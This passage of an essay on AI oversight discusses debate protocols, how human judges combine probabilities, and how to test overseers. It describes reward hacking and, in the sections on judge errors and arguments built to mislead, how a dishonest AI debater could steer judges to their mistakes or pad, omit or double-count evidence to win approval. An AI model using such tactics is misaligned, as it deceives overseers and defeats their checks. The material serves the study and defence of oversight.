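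These experiments also leave the main idea untested, because nobody divided a claim into subclaims with probabilities. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed experiments with language models as an open question for their protocol. Researchers have now trained models with other kinds of debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, as the first evidence that, compared with standard training on feedback from an AI, training with debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task properly. In the study's sample transcripts, one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution and the first replies. Ought's experiment therefore remains the closest test of whether people can judge one step in isolation, and it used short film reviews.

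### When the judge is wrong

The mathematical guarantees assume that the human judge's answers are correct. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 summary, pointed out that if the judge is incoherent, an estimator can't both predict the judge's answers and keep its own probabilities coherent.

The software update shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge answers "true" to any subclaim that seems more likely than not. If an honest estimator puts compatibility at 80% and the prover claims this is too low, the judge answers "true" and the estimator loses 0.2, more than three times the 1/16 at stake on the original question. The estimator can avoid such losses only by giving 100% for each of the four subclaims. The computer's check then forces it to give 100% for the whole update, which is only 55% likely to be safe. The judge no longer has to multiply the probabilities, but the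 protocol rewards the AI systems for ignoring the uncertainty that multiplying would have revealed.

Asking about smaller, more definite facts would reduce this problem. For example, a judge who looks up a version number has little uncertainty to ignore. But many safety questions may not break down into such facts.

Irving replied that safety requires both that the full argument would lead to a safe answer if people judged every step, and that debate training would find that answer. Systematic human errors can break the first condition before the debate begins. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he proposed designing debates to work even if the judge is wrong about a small share of questions and no one knows in advance which ones.

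Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how much control the debaters have over which questions the judge must answer. If a judge is wrong about one question in 100 and the questions come up at random, the error will usually do no harm. But a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to that question can win every time. The argument therefore has to rest on enough different questions that a few wrong answers can't decide it.

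Stability helps with this, but less with each level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and each answer at the bottom has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of error can reach 4% one level up, 16% two levels up and 64% three levels up. For ten-part conjunctions, it can reach 100% after two levels. These are worst cases, but they assume that the debaters can't seek out the judge's mistakes.

Using several judges can lower the error rate if the judges make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues pooled their participants' answers by a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among participants who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0%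 of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could use such a cut-off to decide which questions need a second opinion, although about one in four of the confident answers was still wrong.

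## Testing whether an overseer combines estimates coherently

An organisation choosing overseers or comparing two displays can test directly how well people combine probabilities. Some test items should supply every probability needed, so that each item has one right answer. Others should resemble real work, where overseers can disagree with the AI's numbers.

### Items with one right answer

A researcher can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information to find the right one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

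In a test of combining probabilities, participants need to know the probability of each step, how the steps depend on one another and how the test will score their decisions. Suppose approving a safe update earns one point, approving an unsafe one loses three, and rejecting an update earns nothing. If the update has a probability *p* of being safe, approving it earns an average of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

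which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The test should score each decision against this rule and not against what happens later. Rejecting an update that is 55% likely to be safe is right even if it would have worked.

The items below use that threshold. The steps are independent except in the linked argument.

| Argument | Mean | Simple product | Correct probability | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
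| Two steps: 80%, 85% | 82.5% | 68% | 68% | Reject |
| Four steps: 90%, 80%, 85%, 90% | 86% | 55% | 55% | Reject |
| Eight steps, each 95% | 95% | 66% | 66% | Reject |
| Two linked steps: 80%, 85%, with the 85% rising to 95% if the other step is true | 82.5% | 68% | 76% | Approve |
| Eight steps, each 98% | 98% | 85% | 85% | Approve |

An overseer who averages the estimates will wrongly approve the three arguments that deserve rejection, and one who multiplies them without noticing the link will wrongly reject the linked argument. Without the items that deserve approval, an overseer who rejects everything would look very skilled.

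Most items should use unequal probabilities. If two steps each have a probability of 60%, a person who answers 60% could be averaging them, taking the lower number or copying either one.

### Repeated and slightly changed items

A single answer can't show whether an overseer is biased or merely inconsistent. Suppose Ana and Ben each see the four-step argument three times, with a different topic and order of steps each time so that they don't recognise it. Ana answers 70%, 80% and 90%, and Ben answers 35%, 55% and 75%. For each of them,

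average squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the gap between their average answer and the correct 55%, and variance measures how much their answers differ from each other. In squared percentage points, Ana's error is 625 + 67 = 692 and Ben's is 0 + 267 = 267. Averaging several of Ben's answers would make him accurate, but Ana would still be 25 points too high.

Repeated estimates can also show whether a person keeps to one rule for combining probabilities. In *Choosing Poorly*, Tripp, Sanborn and colleagues repeatedly asked participants to estimate the probability that all of several events happen, or that at least one does. Most participants seemed to pick a rule at random each time, and the rule they used most often was the correct one.

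That is hard to reconcile with Irvine's finding that only 8% of people multiplied. Irvine showed each case only once, but someone who multiplied half the time and averaged half the time would have been about 11 points from both rules and would usually have counted as random. Only 45 of the 251 participants counted as random. The 139 who counted as averaging were within about three points of the mean, so they can't have multiplied in more than about one case in seven. The two results seem to conflict, and an organisation shouldn't assume that either applies to its own overseers.

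Slightly changing the items tests whether a person's answers are stable. If every step of the eight-step argument rises from 95% to 96%, the correct answer rises by 5.8 percentage points, from 66% to 72%, while the mean rises by only one point. A person who averages the steps will seem very stable, so the test shouldn't reward an answer just for moving little. A better measure is the change in the person's answer divided by the change in the correct answer. The ideal score is 1, and a person who averages scores 0.17 here.

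Noise in people's answers makes this hard to measure. If a person's answers to identical items typically vary by 10 points, estimating their average change to within two points takes about 50 pairs of items. A test this long is practical for comparing groups, but not for assessing each candidate.

### Incoherence or disagreement

When an overseer judges a real argument, a gap between their answer and the AI's total may be reasonable. To find out, the test has to ask for the overseer's own probability for each step. It can then split the gap in two:

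answer − AI's total = (answer − own total) + (own total − AI's total).

The first bracket measures how badly the overseer combined their own numbers, and the second measures how much the overseer disagreed with the AI. Suppose Chloe and Dan both give the software update a probability of 70%, while the AI's numbers give 55%.

| | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Own probabilities for the four steps | 95%, 90%, 90%, 95% | 88%, 80%, 85%, 90% |
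| Own total | 73% | 54% |
| Error in combining | −3 points | +16 points |
| Disagreement with the AI | +18 points | −1 point |

Chloe is nearly coherent, but she considers the software more reliable than the AI's estimates suggest. Only a record of outcomes can show whether she is right. Dan accepts the AI's numbers almost exactly but combines them badly, so a calculator would help him.

Testers have to ask for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps are true. If Dan's four numbers were unconditional, any answer from 43% to 80% would be coherent, and he could defend his 70% by saying that the steps are linked.

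Asking for these probabilities can change the answer. In Irvine's first study, people who judged the elements of the legal claim before the whole case gave the case 70% on average, compared with 65% for those who judged the whole case first, so judging the elements first moved people further from the product of the elements' probabilities. In the fourth study, putting numbers on the elements lowered people's answers for the strongest cases but raised them for a case with one weak element. In a case with one "very unlikely" element, 36% of people who were asked only whether each element was proved found for the plaintiff, compared with 22% of those who were asked nothing about the elements.

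A test should therefore randomise the order of the questions and include a group that never gives probabilities for the steps. If that group's conclusions differ from the others', the questions affect the judgement, and the organisation should use the same questions in the test as in real work.

### Measures and baselines

The share of answers that break a rule of probability is easy to calculate, but it misses many large errors. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) looks for a loss function that turns all the contradictions in a set of probabilities into one number. For items with a known answer, the average distance from that answer is more informative, and the direction of the error shows whether the person leans towards approval.

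Wrong decisions matter most, but some are worse than others. Under the scoring rule above, approving an update with a 55% chance of being safe loses an average of 0.8 points, while approving one with a 74% chance loses only 0.04. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses similar measures for language models, comparing their probabilities with exact answers and calculating the loss from the decisions those probabilities lead to. An organisation could give people and AI systems the same items and score both the same way.

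If the AI also recommends a decision, another calculation shows why an overseer loses points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but in the best cases. Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree about 20 cases, and the AI is right in 14. The overseer follows the AI in 10 cases, but the AI is right in only six of them, so the overseer makes 12 mistakes. The ideal decision-maker also follows the AI in 10 cases, but only when it is right, and makes four mistakes. Four of the overseer's mistakes therefore come from following the AI too rarely, and the other eight come from choosing the wrong cases.

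These results should be compared with those of an unaided person, the AI alone, and a program that combines the AI's numbers. The program is always right on items that supply every probability, so people can at best match it. On real arguments, it repeats the AI's errors, and an overseer is useful only if they catch enough of those errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, show why it matters to compare people who use an AI with the AI alone. They asked 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave probabilities before and after a conversation with an AI that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI had beaten both the AI and unaided people. Those participants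 may have succeeded partly by answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and copying the AI otherwise, which won't work once the AI can answer every question they can.

A language model can also replace the human judge. Rahman and colleagues had language models imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After reading debates, these models judged 78.5% of claims correctly, while human judges got 70.1% right.

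A fair comparison also requires the AI to give every overseer the same argument. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which the person answered correctly even though the AI's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the person's success was not evidence of skill at oversight.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists the details researchers should report about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. For an overseer, access to a calculator would be one of the most important details.

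### How many people and how many items

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a new display leads more people to multiply, and hopes for a rise from 4% to 12%, as with Irvine's practice page. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. With 4% and 12%, the formula gives

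7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 = 176,

or about 180 people per group. Irvine's groups had 130 and 121 people, which gives only about a 65% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If the true rise were from 4% to 8%, the test would need about 550 people per group. If the display raised the share to 30%, about 30 would be enough.

A study usually needs fewer participants if it measures how far each answer is from the correct one than if it sorts participants into those who multiply the probabilities and those who don't. In Irvine's study, the answers for two elements at 60% had a standard deviation of about 12 points. With that much variation, about 90 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point improvement.

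Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a display has no effect, so to support the claim that people ignored the number of elements, Irvine first calculated how much lower the four-element answers should have been if people had multiplied. A cautious estimate of the drop was 3.8 points, and the data ruled out a drop that large.

The number of items matters more when the test is used to choose individual overseers. On a test of 12 decisions with a pass mark of 10, a person who guesses passes 2% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes 89% of the time. If averaging gives the wrong decision on half the items, a person who always averages scores at most six.

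It isn't known whether high scorers would be better overseers. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports encouraging evidence that a one-hour test explained 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, and that Bayesian reasoning was one of the skills that predicted accuracy. General skill with numbers seems less useful for selecting overseers. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.25, and it did not predict accuracy once they accounted for other factors.

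### Arguments built to mislead

An overseer who passes the test when the arguments are honest may still fail when an AI is trying to win approval. Testers can instruct an AI to leave out a necessary subclaim, add nearly certain steps, or present one test log as three separate pieces of evidence. Each misleading argument needs an honest version of similar length and difficulty, so that the difference in wrong decisions between the two versions measures the effect of the deception.

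*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose the check is to multiply the AI's probabilities and approve anything above 75%. A program applies it to 100 misleading arguments and approves 20, while overseers using the same check approve 35. Better arithmetic could prevent the extra 15 approvals, but preventing the other 20 would require a better check.

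The proportion of misleading arguments also affects the result. In many experiments, an AI adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so people who trust it do badly. Recchia and colleagues instead used an AI that was right on three of each person's four questions, to study the excessive trust that a usually reliable system can produce. AISI points out that people auditing AI systems may see almost nothing wrong for long periods, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A test could measure skill with equal numbers of honest and misleading arguments, then measure attention by making the misleading ones rare. But if one argument in 50 is misleading, collecting 20 judgements of misleading arguments takes 1,000 judgements.

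People may also learn a trick from one argument and look for it in the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant only one debate. That isn't possible with repeated items, so the testers should analyse each person's first misleading argument separately.

### Paying for truthful answers

The Brier score gives participants a reason to state what they believe, because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest answers score best on average. For items with supplied probabilities, a computer can draw the outcome, and the participant's chance of winning a prize can be 1 minus their squared error. For the four-step argument, answering 55% wins the prize 75% of the time, and answering 86% wins it 66% of the time. With a £6 prize, the better answer earns only about 58p more on average, so many people may not think it worth working out.

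Researchers rarely explain how they set payments. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described what they paid, 47 offered both a base payment and a bonus. Most gave no reason for the amount.

Bonuses may not help, and can make answers worse. When Tripp and colleagues rewarded people for using their single best strategy, the participants became more likely to average, apparently because they misjudged which strategy was best. Recchia and colleagues found that telling people about a £6 bonus made no difference to accuracy. But that bonus depended on whether an AI improved by imitating the participant's questions, and nobody earned it, so the result is weak evidence about paying people directly for accuracy.

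### Which parts researchers have run

Researchers have tried many of these parts separately, but the experiments described here leave several gaps.

| Part of the test | Closest experiments | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied probabilities | Irvine | More than two steps, and linked steps |
| Repeated items | Tripp and colleagues | Arguments from an AI |
| Own probabilities for each step | Irvine; Arkes and colleagues | Comparison with an AI's numbers |
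| Person, AI and both together | Recchia and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | Arguments divided into subclaims |
| Misleading arguments | Carro and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Subclaims with probabilities |
| Small changes to the inputs | AISI knew of none with human overseers | The whole experiment |

AISI also wants researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants, and recommends small trials to improve the design of these experiments. A trial of the test described here could begin with the two-step and eight-step items, which need no AI system and would show whether people's answers fall as an argument gets longer.
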